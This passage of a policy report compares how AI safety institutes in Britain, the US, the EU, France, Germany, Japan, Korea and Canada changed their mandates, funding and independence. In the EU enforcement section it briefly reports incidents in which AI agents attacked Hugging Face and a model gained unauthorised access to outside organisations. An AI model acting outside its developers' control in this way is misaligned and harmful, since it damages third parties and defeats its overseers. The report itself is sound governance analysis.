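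The government has moved the institute into the Cabinet Office, which brings it closer to the prime minister than it was when Kyle promised to put it at arm's length. Parliament can protect a small research body, as it did when it passed an act for ARIA, a public agency that funds high-risk research.

The binding commitments Kyle promised would have made the institute less dependent on companies, and might have made it harder for the White House to interrupt the institute's early access to models in September 2026. He also promised independence, which would have made the institute less dependent on ministers. An act passed in 2024 could have listed bias among the institute's functions, and Kyle would then have had to ask Parliament to remove it. An act passed after February 2025 would probably have left bias out, and the omission would have stood until Parliament changed it.

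### Who can dismiss the head

Congress once had a stronger way to protect an agency's independence. Since the Supreme Court decided *Humphrey's Executor v. United States* in 1935, it had been able to create commissions whose members the president could dismiss only for a specific cause, such as neglect of duty. In March 2025 Trump fired Rebecca Slaughter, a Democratic member of the Federal Trade Commission, because keeping her was inconsistent with his administration's priorities. She sued and lost the case on 29 June 2026.

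In *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026), six justices of the U.S. Supreme Court held that the Federal Trade Commission exercises executive power and that the Constitution therefore entitles the president to remove its members at will. They overruled whatever remained of *Humphrey's Executor* (1935). The three dissenters objected that the ruling upset more than a century of law and practice. On the same day, in *Trump v. Cook*, the court upheld the removal protection for governors of the Federal Reserve, citing the central bank's distinct history.

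The ruling directly concerned only the Federal Trade Commission, but dozens of other agencies have similar rules that are now "on precarious legal footing", according to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026). The ruling left open whether Congress can still protect lower-ranking officers appointed by the head of a department. The director in Obernolte's bill would probably be one of these, since the commerce secretary would appoint them. The Congressional Research Service adds that the ruling may affect the job protection of ordinary civil servants. Gillian Metzger, a law professor at Columbia University, told the ABA Journal that the ruling's language on the president's power to remove subordinates was "extraordinarily broad".

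The decision means that designers of an American AI safety agency may have to choose between giving it enforcement powers and protecting its leaders from dismissal. An agency that licensed models or fined companies would clearly exercise executive power, so the president could dismiss its leaders at will. The court accepted that a body with no executive power might be different. An institute that only tests models and publishes its findings has a better claim to that exception, but it could not make companies do anything. No court has ruled on such a case, and a testing office inside the Commerce Department would have a weak claim.

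Congress still has other ways to limit a president's influence. The Congressional Research Service lists several, including Senate confirmation for more officials, quorum rules, and votes that need support from both parties. The last two suit commissions better than a centre with one director, and they can leave an agency unable to act. Congress can also prescribe how an agency works. For example, it could replace the optional publication clause in Obernolte's bill with a duty to publish a summary of every evaluation, without dangerous details, within a fixed time. A president could still dismiss a director who published an embarrassing result, but the next director would have the same legal duty.

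## How AI safety bodies changed in the EU, France and Germany

Unlike the UK institute and the US centre, the European Union's AI Office has a basis in statute, the AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024. Since then the EU has postponed many of the act's rules, partly to help European companies compete, but has kept to the timetable for the office's powers over the most capable models. France set up a national institute in 2025 and Germany set one up in 2026, and both made security prominent from the start.

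### An enforcer inside the Commission

The AI Office is part of the European Commission, the EU's executive, and not an independent agency. The decision that founded the office (European Commission, 2024) placed it inside the Commission's directorate-general for communications networks, content and technology and made it subject to that directorate's annual management plan. The commissioner in charge is Henna Virkkunen, executive vice-president for technological sovereignty.

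The European AI Office has always had to promote AI as well as regulate it. data.europa.eu's *The European AI Office* describes the office's mission as supporting "those building Europe's AI future". The European Commission's *European AI Office* page lists tasks that include investigating possible breaches of the AI Act and encouraging innovation to enhance the EU's "competitiveness and economic growth". Two of the office's six units have titles that refer to regulation or safety. The other four cover AI and robotics research, innovation policy, AI for societal good, and health.

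Pisonero Hernández reports in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office* that Virkkunen told a member of the European Parliament in 2026 that the European Commission's AI Office had more than 140 staff. Just over 40 of them worked in the AI safety unit, most with technical backgrounds. The UK institute, which has no law to enforce, has more than twice as many technical staff.

The EU AI Office does not control its own budget. In July 2026 EU legislators added a clause to the AI Act requiring "adequate resources" for enforcement, but left the amount to the annual budget procedure. They also let the office recover some enforcement costs from companies that break the rules. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) cites a finding by the think tank Pour Demain that planned staffing and funding looked inadequate. Pour Demain recommended at least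 160 people for supervising general-purpose models by 2030, roughly four times as many as the safety unit has now.

### What the office can demand from developers

General-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, can do a wide range of tasks. Their developers have had duties under the AI Act since August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. Christoph describes three powers the office can use in sequence. It can demand documents and information from a developer. If these are not enough, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to evaluate it. If it finds a breach or a serious risk, it can require the developer to reduce the risk, restrict the model or withdraw it from the market. A developer can also offer commitments, which the Commission can make legally binding.

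The Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The €15 million limit therefore applies only to companies with a turnover below €500 million. For Alphabet, Google's parent company, 3% would be more than €9 billion.

EU officials can demand far more access to AI models than the UK institute or the US centre can. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) lets them require access to a model's source code and its weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. They can ask for every level of access the company's own employees have, and they can make the company switch off any logging that would record what the testers do. In urgent cases, the Commission can keep a model off the market before it opens formal proceedings. When it appoints outside experts, it must consider any contracts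 they have had with AI developers over at least the previous 12 months.

*The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, from the European Commission, calls the office's technical dialogues with companies "a first tool of choice" and says they will continue. Dialogue can solve a problem faster than a legal case, but outsiders cannot see whether the office asked hard questions or accepted vague answers.

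The Commission has also created ways for other people to raise concerns. GRC Report's *Europe Starts Enforcing Key Provisions of the AI Act* lists a public complaint form, a secure channel for whistleblowers at AI companies, and a process for businesses that build products on other companies' models. A panel of 60 independent scientists can also formally alert the office to serious risks. These are what McCubbins and colleagues called fire alarms. The whistleblower channel should work better than public complaints, because a company's employees know about dangers that its customers don't see. However, the complaints go to the office itself, so they can expose a negligent company but offer little help if the office neglects its own work.

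### The competitiveness agenda and the Digital Omnibus

In September 2024 Mario Draghi, a former president of the European Central Bank, warned in a report for the European Commission that Europe was falling behind the United States and China, partly because of the burden of regulation. The Commission then began a programme to simplify EU law. In November 2025 it proposed the Digital Omnibus on AI, a set of amendments to the AI Act. In the accompanying memorandum, the Commission linked the proposal to its promise to strengthen competitiveness and "lighten the regulatory burdens".

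The Omnibus came into force on 27 July 2026, according to the timeline kept by Digital Policy Alert. That was six days before the AI Act's rules on high-risk uses, such as software that screens job applicants, were due to apply. These rules require developers to deal with bias, inaccuracy and unpredictable behaviour, among other problems. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) changed the act as follows:

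| Subject | Change |
|---|---|
| Listed high-risk uses | Rules delayed from August 2026 to December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in regulated products | Rules delayed to August 2028 |
| Marking of AI-generated content | Four more months for systems already on the market |
| Staff knowledge of AI | Companies must support it but need not guarantee any particular level |
| Sexual images | New bans on AI that produces child abuse material or realistic intimate images without consent |
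| Bias | More companies may process sensitive personal data to detect and correct it |
| AI Office | Sole supervision of many systems built by the developers of the underlying models, and of AI in the largest online platforms and search engines |

To justify the main delay, legislators pointed out that the technical standards companies would use to show compliance were late, as were many of the national authorities that would supervise them. This is fair, since a company cannot easily prove that it meets a requirement nobody has yet spelled out. But the EU could instead have finished the standards sooner or enforced the clearer rules first, so choosing a long delay also reflects the weight legislators gave to costs.

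Legislators added to both halves of the office's mandate. The new supervisory role gives it considerably more to do, and it must also tell national authorities within four months whether it will act on their requests and, if not, why. The Omnibus also allows it to run a regulatory sandbox, a supervised setting in which companies develop and test new products, with priority for smaller firms.

The United States had been objecting to foreign regulation of its AI companies. At the Paris summit in February 2025, Vice President JD Vance warned that excessive regulation could kill the industry just as it was taking off. That June, the Commerce Department gave the US centre its task of resisting burdensome foreign rules. These objections may have strengthened the case for delay inside the EU, but they are weak evidence of what caused the delay, because the Commission had its own economic reasons.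 If the US government mainly wanted to protect the leading American developers, it got little from the Omnibus, which left the EU's powers over their general-purpose models in place.

### The first enforcement test

The office began using its new powers within weeks. In October 2026 Virkkunen said at a summit in Dublin that it had sent requests for information to OpenAI and Anthropic. Euronews first reported the requests in *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). They concerned two incidents that summer, according to Bot Mutiny's summary of that report, *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026). In one, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, and in the other, an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. Both companies had volunteered documents, but the office found the documents insufficient.

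The incidents involved AI systems acting outside their developers' control, so the office's first known use of its power to compel companies served the safety aim. It also targeted American companies whose government opposes such regulation.

Constantin (2026), in *'AI must remain under human direction'*, reports that lawyers dispute whether the AI Act covers these cases. Some argue that the act's research exemption applies to tests of this kind. If they are right, the office could regulate a model once it was on sale but might have no power over an escape during development. That would be a serious gap, because companies usually run their most capable and least understood models internally first.

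Stanciuc (2026) reported on 6 December, in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, that the Commission was still studying the companies' answers and could open formal investigations that month. The lack of fines so far is weak evidence about the office's resolve. Christoph compares the office's position with early enforcement of the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. The Commission opened a case against X within months of that law's main rules taking effect for the largest platforms, but none of the early cases led to a fine in the first year.

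### What the law protected

The AI Act has protected the office's mandate better than executive decisions protected the mandates of the UK institute and the US centre. Changing the act took the Commission more than eight months and required the agreement of the Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments. Peter Kyle dropped bias from the UK institute's remit in a day, while the EU postponed its rules on bias but kept them in law with a new date. Legislators could postpone the rules again, but they would have to do so in public.

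The law protects the office's timing and resources much less. It does not say how many people should examine models, or how soon the Commission must open a case after an incident. The Commission proposed lighter rules to improve competitiveness, and it also decides whether to fine a company. A future commissioner could therefore weaken enforcement without amending the act, by leaving posts empty or letting dialogues drag on. There is no clear sign of this so far, since the office has gained staff and used its powers quickly. The delays are a policy change that legislators made openly, not mission drift by the office.

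### France's network

France launched its Institut national pour l'évaluation et la sécurité de l'intelligence artificielle (INESIA) on 31 January 2025, just before hosting the Paris summit. INESIA is a network of four existing bodies:

- ANSSI, the national cybersecurity agency;
- Inria, a public research institute for computer science;
- LNE, the national laboratory for measurement and testing;
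- PEReN, a government unit with expertise in digital platforms.

Two French government bodies jointly steer INESIA: the General Secretariat for Defence and National Security, which works for the prime minister, and the Directorate General for Enterprise, which handles industrial policy. INESIA has therefore answered to one body concerned with security and another concerned with competitiveness since it was created. Neither body's main job is to protect the public from faulty or unfair AI.

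The founding statements fit this arrangement. LNE (2025) said INESIA's purposes were national security and public trust, and called trust fundamental to widespread AI adoption. *Comité interministériel de l’Intelligence artificielle* (2025), a government dossier on making France an AI power, also presents the institute as a way to create trust. An institute can earn trust by finding and fixing dangerous flaws, but if ministers value trust mainly because it speeds up adoption, they have less reason to welcome a finding that would slow adoption.

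The expertise of INESIA's members may broaden its work. LNE had carried out more than 1,500 evaluations of AI systems, including robots and image-processing software, before INESIA existed. Inria has launched a €13.5 million research programme on evaluating the safety and reliability of AI, according to LaLIST's *Lancement du programme Évaluation de l’IA* (2026). The programme belongs to one member of the network, and its budget is well under a quarter of what the UK institute spends in a year. INESIA also studies how AI affects the security of critical information systems, and it presented this work at a scientific meeting described in ANSSI's *Retour sur la journée scientifique de l'INESIA*.

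INESIA has been slow to publish. Its first publications came out on 7 December 2026, nearly two years after its launch, according to Boursorama's *La France avance ses pions dans la sécurité de l'IA* (2026), whereas the UK institute published its first technical report about six months after it opened. The Boursorama article describes France as far behind in building models and presents the publications as part of its effort to gain influence in AI safety. A network like INESIA can start without new buildings or a new law, and because each member keeps its own staff, no single official can easily redirect all of them. But this structure also makes it easier for a subject such as loss of control to be taken up by no member, since each has other work to do.

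### Germany's institute

Germany's National Security Council, a group of senior ministers, decided on 8 June 2026 to create an AI institute, DE-AISI. Die Zeit's *Bundesregierung gründet Sicherheitsinstitut für künstliche Intelligenz* (2026) reported that the institute would assess the risks of AI and examine laws for use in a crisis. Wählisch (2026), in *What Germany's AI Security Institute Could Learn From Other Countries*, writes that a public debate about whether attackers could use Anthropic's Mythos model against the German financial system had drawn attention to the subject. The institute began work in Berlin at the end of August without a ceremony, according to *Deutsches KI-Sicherheitsinstitut geht in Berlin an den Start* (2026).

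Germany's AI Safety and Security Institute so far has no legal form of its own. In *Germany Establishes an AI Safety and Security Institute*, Pralle, Frei and colleagues (2026) describe a "virtual" institute that draws on two existing agencies. The Federal Office for Information Security covers security, and the Federal Network Agency, which regulates telecommunications and energy networks, covers safety. The digital ministry has spoken publicly for the project. The institute will have no regulatory powers, since the AI Office and national authorities enforce the AI Act.

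The council's decision seems to have mainly concerned cybersecurity, but the government has since promised a broader remit in a second phase. Outside proposals would add chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks and loss of control over AI. The government's August announcement also asked the institute to assess the opportunities of advanced AI and to share security findings with businesses and civil society. The German institute may therefore move in the opposite direction from the British one, starting with a narrow security task and widening it. Whether this improves safety depends on how much of the new work addresses loss of control rather than opportunities.

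Pralle and colleagues also list as unsettled the institute's financial flexibility and its permanent location, for which four cities are competing. They discuss making the institute a limited company owned by the federal government, which could help with pay and flexibility. This would do little to insulate it from the government, because under German law the owner of such a company can give its managers binding instructions. Some interest groups want the institute kept clearly apart from regulators so that developers will trust it with sensitive information, but the first two bodies to host it are both regulators.

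### A change in the model

Security was among the main purposes of INESIA and the German institute when they opened, so neither has drifted toward it. France cannot have been imitating the UK, which renamed its institute two weeks later, but Germany used the UK institute as an example after the renaming. Two institutes are too few to establish a trend, but they suggest that governments no longer see a broad safety mandate as the obvious place to start.

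The names of the French and German institutes are ambiguous, because *sécurité* and *Sicherheit* can each mean either safety or security. English writers translate the German institute's name both ways. The bodies that founded and steer the institutes are better evidence of their focus. A defence secretariat helps direct the French institute, and a national security council created the German one.

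The national institutes may also focus on security because they are sensibly specialising in what EU law does not cover. EU treaties leave national security to the member states, while the AI Act sets common rules on discrimination and other harms to individuals. But this division of labour works only if the EU rules are in force, and the high-risk rules on bias will not apply until December 2027 at the earliest. Until then, people rejected by a biased hiring system will have to rely on data protection law and older laws against discrimination, and neither national institute has a clear duty to test such systems for bias.

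## How AI safety bodies changed in Japan, Korea, Canada and elsewhere

Japan, South Korea and Canada each founded an AI safety institute in 2024. All three still have "safety" in their names, but their governments' plans for them have diverged. Japan wants its institute to have many more staff and to pursue competitiveness and security aims. South Korea has written its institute into law. Canada's institute is now a small part of a national strategy that mainly encourages people and businesses to use AI.

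### Japan

Prime Minister Fumio Kishida called for a Japanese AI safety institute in December 2023. It opened two months later inside the Information-technology Promotion Agency, a public body under the economy ministry and the Digital Agency. An overview by the Japan AI Safety Institute (2025) lists its original tasks as studying safety standards, working out how to test AI systems and cooperating with institutes abroad. The institute's *National Status Report on AI Safety in Japan 2025* (2026) defines AI safety about as broadly as Britain did in 2023. Japan's definition covers fairness and privacy as well as physical, psychological and economic harm.

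For two years, Japan's AI Safety Institute mostly wrote guides for companies on subjects such as red-teaming and training data quality. In April 2026, Japan's Cabinet Office judged this inadequate in *AISI機能強化の方向性（案）*, a draft plan for strengthening the institute. It concluded that the institute lacked the resources to build its own testing tools or evaluate models. The institute also did not check models for backdoors or deliberate manipulation of users. The Cabinet Office blamed a shortage of people and money. The institute had 31 staff, some of whom also worked elsewhere, and had received ¥380 million in a supplementary budget for fiscal 2024.

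In December 2025, two months after becoming prime minister, Sanae Takaichi ordered a large expansion of Japan's AI Safety Institute. She wanted 200 staff, to match the UK institute. The next supplementary budget provided ¥8.8 billion (about $59 million at the exchange rate the Cabinet Office used), though some of this pays another laboratory to study the safety of robots. The Cabinet Office plans a slower expansion than Takaichi's order suggests, with 60 staff in fiscal 2026 and 100 by fiscal 2028.

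The draft plan also rewrites the institute's mission, so that its overall purpose would be to help make Japan the easiest country in the world in which to develop and use AI. Under that purpose, the institute would help trustworthy AI products spread, strengthen Japanese competitiveness through international standards, and deter AI-related threats to national security, including harm to people's lives and property. Safety would remain in the mission, but partly as a means of getting more people to use AI.

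The planned work is broader than this mission suggests. The Cabinet Office wants the institute to test whether frontier models could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. The institute would also support government inquiries into biased AI in schools and hiring, the kind of harm that British ministers removed from the UK institute's remit. The Cabinet Office asked other ministries to lend 13 officials. Five would mainly write guidelines for industries such as healthcare and robotics, and three would work on AI security and national security. The plan covers malfunctions in places such as power grids but includes no programme of alignment research.

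Officials may judge Japan's AI Safety Institute by its effect on investment. In a published programme plan, Japan's Cabinet Office names higher private investment in AI as the intended result of the institute's new guides and tests. Saito's *AISIへの期待* (2026), in which a Cabinet Office official sets out the government's expectations to the institute's industry partners, begins with Japan's low use of AI. Only 27% of individuals had used generative AI in 2024, compared with 70% in the United States and 81% in China. Investment is easy to measure, so Holmstrom and Milgrom's multitask model predicts that staff will favour guides that reassure companies over tests that might alarm them.

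Japan's AI law had a similar emphasis. Parliament passed the AI Promotion Act in May 2025, and the act took full effect that September. It lets the government investigate harmful uses of AI and advise companies, but it has no penalties, according to Nihon Jiji Shimbun's *AI法見直し、高性能AIに安全確保の義務と罰則付き命令を検討 政府の作業部会が素案* (2026). In the Basic Plan it adopted under the act in December 2025, the government promised to double the institute's staff. A draft of the plan also included subsidies for small businesses that adopt AI and a proposal to loosen privacy rules to help developers train models, as Asia News Network's *Japanese government plans to double staff tasked with checking AI safety* reported.

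In 2026 the government began to move toward binding rules. It revised the Basic Plan after only six months, with models such as Anthropic's Mythos in mind, according to Jiji Press' *Japan to Enhance Global Cooperation on AI Risks* (2026). In November a government working group discussed a draft that would require providers of the most capable models to take safety measures and report to the state. It would also let ministers issue orders and penalise companies that disobeyed. The group's terms of reference mention both AI that behaves unexpectedly and AI that criminals misuse. But *Japan to Revise AI Law to Introduce Penalties* (2026) describes the duty in the outline that followed on 27 November as preventing cyberattacks. The working group has not yet decided what part the institute would play.

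Competitiveness remains at least as important as before. Two days before that outline appeared, the Japanese government said it would declare an aim of becoming the leading AI nation after the United States and China. It plans to include this aim in its national security documents, according to *Japan to Declare Aim to Become AI Nation after U.S., China* (2026).

### Korea

The Korean institute opened in Pangyo, south of Seoul, on 27 November 2024. It belongs to the Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute, a public laboratory under the Ministry of Science and ICT. The ministry founded it to deal with risks from AI's technical limitations, misuse and loss of control, according to Asia Business Daily's *'AI Safety Research Institute' Opens in Pangyo*. Its first director, Kim Myung-joo, stressed that the institute was not a regulatory agency and hoped that parliament would pass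 the AI Basic Act, according to Asia Business Daily's *Kim Myung-joo, Inaugural Director, "Active International Cooperation"*.

Korea's parliament passed a law providing for the institute the following month, within weeks of the institute's opening. The law, which CSET has translated as the *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust* (2025), took effect on 22 January 2026. Supporters of the US centre, by contrast, have been trying since 2024 to have it written into law.

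The act also promotes the AI industry, but it gives much of that work to other bodies. The law firm Cooley (2026) describes a separate AI Policy Center responsible for developing the industry, and a national committee under the president that oversees AI policy. The United States similarly separated nuclear licensing from nuclear promotion in 1974. The separation is weaker in Korea because the science minister is responsible for both the policy centre and the safety institute.

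The law has stayed in force through a change of government. Lee Jae-myung won the presidency in June 2025 and made AI a priority for economic growth. He belongs to a rival party of the president under whom the institute opened. In December parliament amended the law to reorganise the presidential committee, according to MLex's *South Korea AI Basic Act amendment approved*. The amended law's contents list, published by the Korea Legislation Research Institute (2026), still includes an article on the AI Safety Institute.

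It is too early to know how well the statute protects the institute's work, partly because no Korean minister is known to have tried to redirect the institute. The Stimson Center's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* describes the government's preparations during 2025 as insufficient, and the ministry has promised companies at least a year before it imposes fines.

### Canada

Canada's April 2024 budget set aside C$50 million over five years for an AI safety institute. The government launched it that November inside the federal innovation department. The Logic reported at the time that the institute's mandate included testing models, but that officials had not decided which risks to test for or whether to seek access to models before release. The Canadian Institute for Advanced Research, which already ran much of the national AI strategy, was to fund outside researchers.

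The institute was always a small part of a larger industrial programme. The same budget provided C$100 million to help small and medium-sized businesses build and use AI, according to the Government of Canada's *Question Period Note*, and much more for computing power. AI adoption became more prominent after Mark Carney replaced Justin Trudeau as prime minister in 2025 and appointed Evan Solomon as Canada's first AI minister. BetaKit's *Canada's AI and Buy Canadian strategies likely to launch in 2026* reported plans to spend nearly C$926 million on public computing infrastructure, including C$800 million from the previous government's programme.

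Solomon's department, Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada, describes safety as a condition for adoption. Its *Question Period Note* (2025) on why the institute exists calls safety "critical to building public trust in AI systems". In a statement recorded by the Senate of Canada, the government said that "adoption moves at the speed of trust". This gives an industry minister a reason to fund safety research, but a weaker reason to fund research on dangers the public does not know about, since these do not yet reduce its trust.

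Canada's national strategy of June 2026, *AI for All*, contains C$2.3 billion in spending. *Amii gets share of federal funding in AI strategy* (Swensrude, 2026) lists C$50 million for the safety institute and C$130 million for turning AI research into commercial products. Accounts differ on whether the safety institute's money is new. Digital Watch's *Canada expands AI strategy with safety measures* describes it as an expansion, but a table by the consultancy Counsel Public Affairs attributes it to the 2024 budget. If the consultancy is right, the institute's funding still averages C$10 million a year, less than a tenth of the UK institute's budget.

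The strategy could also create a conflict of interest. It allows a new sovereign wealth fund to invest in "national champions", according to the Canadian Franchise Association's *Ottawa's AI strategy includes more than $2.3-billion for training, adoption and startups*. If the fund invests in a company that builds advanced models, the government would own part of a business whose products its institute may need to criticise.

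The known work of Canada's institute does not show a turn away from safety. In July 2025 it joined the UK institute in launching the Alignment Project. A year later it published an argument that evaluators should disclose as much as possible about their methods but withhold details that could help someone build a weapon. So far, the Canadian government has mainly changed how much it spends outside the institute.

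### Singapore, India and Australia

In 2024, Singapore gave the role of safety institute to the Digital Trust Centre, a university research centre that was already developing tools to help businesses share data and use AI responsibly. A reputation for reliable technology is a commercial advantage for a small country that sells services to the region. The institute has recently worked on how to test complete AI products, not just the models inside them. This work is useful to companies that buy AI as well as to safety researchers.

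India announced its AI safety institute in January 2025 as part of the IndiaAI Mission, a national programme that also pays for computing power, datasets and start-ups. Safety was therefore one component of a programme whose purpose was development. Several universities and research bodies share the institute's work.

Australia joined the international network in November 2024 but did not announce its own institute until a year later. By then Britain and the United States had removed "safety" from their institutes' names, but Australia still used the word in its institute's name. The Australian and Indian institutes are too new for anyone to judge whether they have drifted.

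### Comparing Japan, Korea and Canada

The table applies the five signs of drift to the three older institutes.

| Sign | Japan | Korea | Canada |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated mandate | Draft adds competitiveness and national security | Safety, now in statute | Safety, presented as a basis for adoption |
| Work by type of risk | Mostly general guides; tests for weapons and cyber risks planned; bias included | Misuse and loss of control in the founding mandate; current division unclear | Includes alignment and testing methods; division unclear |
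| Money and staff | Large increase in money; about 30 staff in March 2026 | No clear trend | C$50 million over five years; possibly no increase |
| Freedom to publish | Publishes guides and tools; security clearances planned | No reported restriction | Favours openness, except for dangerous details |
| Who can overrule the head | Several ministries, led by the Cabinet Office | Science minister, within the statute | Ministers in charge of innovation and AI |

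None of the three has clearly drifted. Japan's institute comes closest, because the government has proposed giving it a new purpose and the money to pursue it. But the institute did so little testing before 2026 that the expansion could increase its work on dangerous models even if most of the new staff help industry. In that case, the institute would have added to its mission (mission creep) without drifting from safety. Whether that happens depends on which posts it fills first.

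Japan's institute also has an unusual structure, with twelve ministries and agencies and five research bodies taking part. The institute complains that its many layers of governance prevent quick decisions, but those layers would also make it harder for one minister to redirect it. The Cabinet Office now wants formal joint responsibility for the institute. This would require a change in the law, and might make the institute's work faster and easier to control from the centre.

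### The international network

The International Network of AI Safety Institutes grew out of a statement that governments issued at the Seoul summit in May 2024. It first met in San Francisco that November, on the initiative of the United States. Its ten members were Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Korea, Singapore, Britain and the United States. In their founding statement, the members said they aimed to "advance AI safety", help governments understand the risks of advanced AI and suggest solutions (International Network of AI Safety Institutes, 2024). Their four priorities were research, testing, shared guidance, and the inclusion of countries at every level of development.

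Thirteen months later, at a meeting in San Diego, they renamed themselves the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Yoo (2025), in *Global AI safety group rebranding reflects changing focus, South Korea says*, reported that the change followed "UK-led calls" to drop the old name. The head of Korea's institute confirmed the new name and said the network had to realign its priorities with rapid changes in AI. Britain also became the network's coordinator.

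The international network's purpose changed along with its name. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* gives the aim as building shared ways to measure and evaluate what advanced AI can do. This is narrower than the 2024 aim, which included finding solutions. CADE's *International network refocuses on advanced AI measurement and evaluation science* also describes a change of mandate.

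The members' discussions show why this narrowing matters. In the UK AI Security Institute's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*, published in February 2026, they agreed that every evaluation needs a clear objective, that evaluators should report their uncertainty, and that tests should consider different languages and cultures. They did not agree on whether evaluations should use risk models, which are accounts of how the ability being tested could lead to real-world harm. For a test of chemistry knowledge, a risk model might set out which steps in making a poison the AI model could help with and which would still need a laboratory. Without a risk model, a government can have an accurate score and still not know how dangerous the AI model is. But some useful tests, such as public benchmarks of general ability, do not measure risk, so the members had a reason to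 leave the question open.

The members' practical work has changed less than the new name implies. Testing was one of the original priorities, and members had already run joint exercises on AI agents and on how models behave in different languages. In July 2026, at a meeting in Seoul, they completed their first guidance on good practice. The UK AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) describes it as advice for independent evaluators on choosing tests, drawing out a model's full abilities and making results comparable. Several members published short papers alongside it, including France's INESIA, whose paper appeared five months before the December publications that Boursorama called INESIA's first.

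A neutral name may have helped to keep the United States in the network, since the Trump administration had removed "safety" from its centre's name six months earlier. Nobody has published evidence that the US government asked for the change, and Britain had already renamed its institute. If American membership was the reason, the members gave up a name that stated their purpose to keep the country whose companies build most of the leading models. That could be good for safety, provided that the institutes still look for dangers in their work at home.

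### From safety to action to impact

The titles of the international AI summits changed in a similar way:

| Date | Place | Title |
|---|---|---|
| November 2023 | Bletchley Park, Britain | AI Safety Summit |
| May 2024 | Seoul, hosted by Korea and Britain | AI Seoul Summit |
| February 2025 | Paris | AI Action Summit |
| February 2026 | India | AI Impact Summit |

The change in summit titles is weaker evidence of a general retreat from safety than it looks, because each summit had a different host. France wanted to attract investment and India wanted AI to serve development, and both might have chosen the same titles in 2023. The institutes' network also still met at the Paris and Indian summits, and it published its list of agreed testing principles in connection with the Indian one.

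The movement has not all been in one direction. On 9 November 2026 the French government, which had left "safety" out of its summit's title, hosted an international meeting on AI security. *Japans Premierministerin fordert mehr KI‑Sicherheit, stimmt internationelen Regeln aber nicht zu* (Ziegler, 2026) reports that Japan's prime minister, Takaichi, took part and called for closer cooperation but did not sign the closing document. She has been trying since December 2025 to bring the next available summit to Japan. If she succeeds, the title her government chooses would be a small clue to its priorities.

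### Elections, Washington or industrial plans

Changes of governing party explain little about what happened to these institutes. Japan and Canada changed prime ministers but kept the same parties in power, while Korea elected a president from a rival party but kept its institute's name and legal basis. Individual leaders mattered more. Takaichi ordered the expansion of Japan's institute about two months after taking office, and Carney created Solomon's post.

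American policy probably had some influence. In its case for reform, Japan's Cabinet Office said the British and American institutes had shifted toward security and standards, and noted that the United States had signed agreements with Japan and Korea that cover industry standards. But Japan, Korea and Canada all faced the same change in American policy in 2025, so that change alone cannot explain why Japan drafted a new mission for its institute while Korea kept the old one.

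Of the possible explanations for the institutes' commercial emphasis, industrial plans fit the evidence best. Japan, Korea and Canada had all linked safety to economic growth before Trump returned to office. Japan's innovation strategy for 2024 put competitiveness and AI safety under a single heading, according to the Japan AI Safety Institute (2026). Canada created its institute in a budget package for the AI industry, and Korea's parliament passed a single act to promote both safety and growth. But these plans existed from the beginning, so they explain less well why the commercial emphasis grew when it did.

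The capabilities of AI models are another cause. Japan's government moved toward penalties in 2026 because it feared AI-assisted cyberattacks, even as its industrial ambitions grew. A theory that considered only elections, Washington and industry would have predicted a move away from penalties.

Three countries are too few to separate these explanations. Even if each of the first three causes were either present or absent, there would be eight possible combinations, and three countries can cover at most three of them. The causes also arrived close together, mostly in 2025. Successive dated drafts of the Japanese mission statement, with each ministry's comments, would probably help more to separate them than evidence from another country.

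## How ARIA and DARPA shield long-term research from politics

Governments that want research to outlast a change of minister have sometimes given it to an agency with unusual freedom. The best-known example is the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which the US government founded in 1958 after the Soviet Union launched the first satellite. DARPA paid for the computer network that grew into the internet. In 2022 the British Parliament passed an act creating the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) on the same model. Both agencies fund research that will probably fail but would matter a great deal if it worked. Neither agency is an AI safety institute, but ARIA's £59 million Safeguarded AI programme shows how safety research can change in a body that ministers cannot easily direct.

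### How the agencies work

DARPA has no laboratories of its own. Around 100 programme managers choose problems and pay outside teams to work on them. Most managers come from universities, companies or the armed forces and leave after three to five years. A new programme needs approval from the head of a technical office and from DARPA's director, but usually from nobody higher. Congress lets DARPA hire experts outside the normal civil service process and pay them more. Since 1989 it has also let DARPA use "other transactions", agreements exempt from most federal purchasing rules, so small companies can take part without learning those rules.

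ARIA's founders copied much of this. The agency had 16 programme directors, its equivalent of programme managers, when its leaders gave evidence to the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee in September 2025 (*Work of the Advanced Research and Invention Agency*, 2025). The committee's chair put ARIA's budget at £1 billion over five years and DARPA's at $4 billion a year. ARIA is exempt from the ordinary public procurement rules.

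Fixed terms bring in people with new ideas, but the turnover makes it harder to keep a shared sense of mission. ARIA recruits programme directors in groups, roughly every two years. About three-quarters of the first group had mainly academic backgrounds, so ARIA's managers looked for people from industry for the second. Applications for a third group, who will start in May 2027, closed in September 2026. A future chief executive could change most of ARIA's research within a few years just by choosing different programme directors.

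### From an idea to a funded programme

Ilan Gur, ARIA's first chief executive, explained to the committee how a programme begins. A new director usually arrives with a strong idea and must come up with at least one more before pursuing it. The director discusses the ideas with researchers, publishes a short "thesis" about what might be possible, and invites comments from anyone. The director then asks the chief executive for a budget, in a request that must also address the programme's social and ethical risks.

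If the chief executive agrees, ARIA invites research teams to apply. Outside experts review the proposals, but the programme director can disagree with them. Gur described directors turning down a leading figure in a field because a junior researcher's idea fitted the programme better. Directors review each project every quarter and can stop those that are not working. The first director to launch a programme shut down two projects within six months. A programme lasts three to five years, after which ARIA may fund a successor or leave the work to others.

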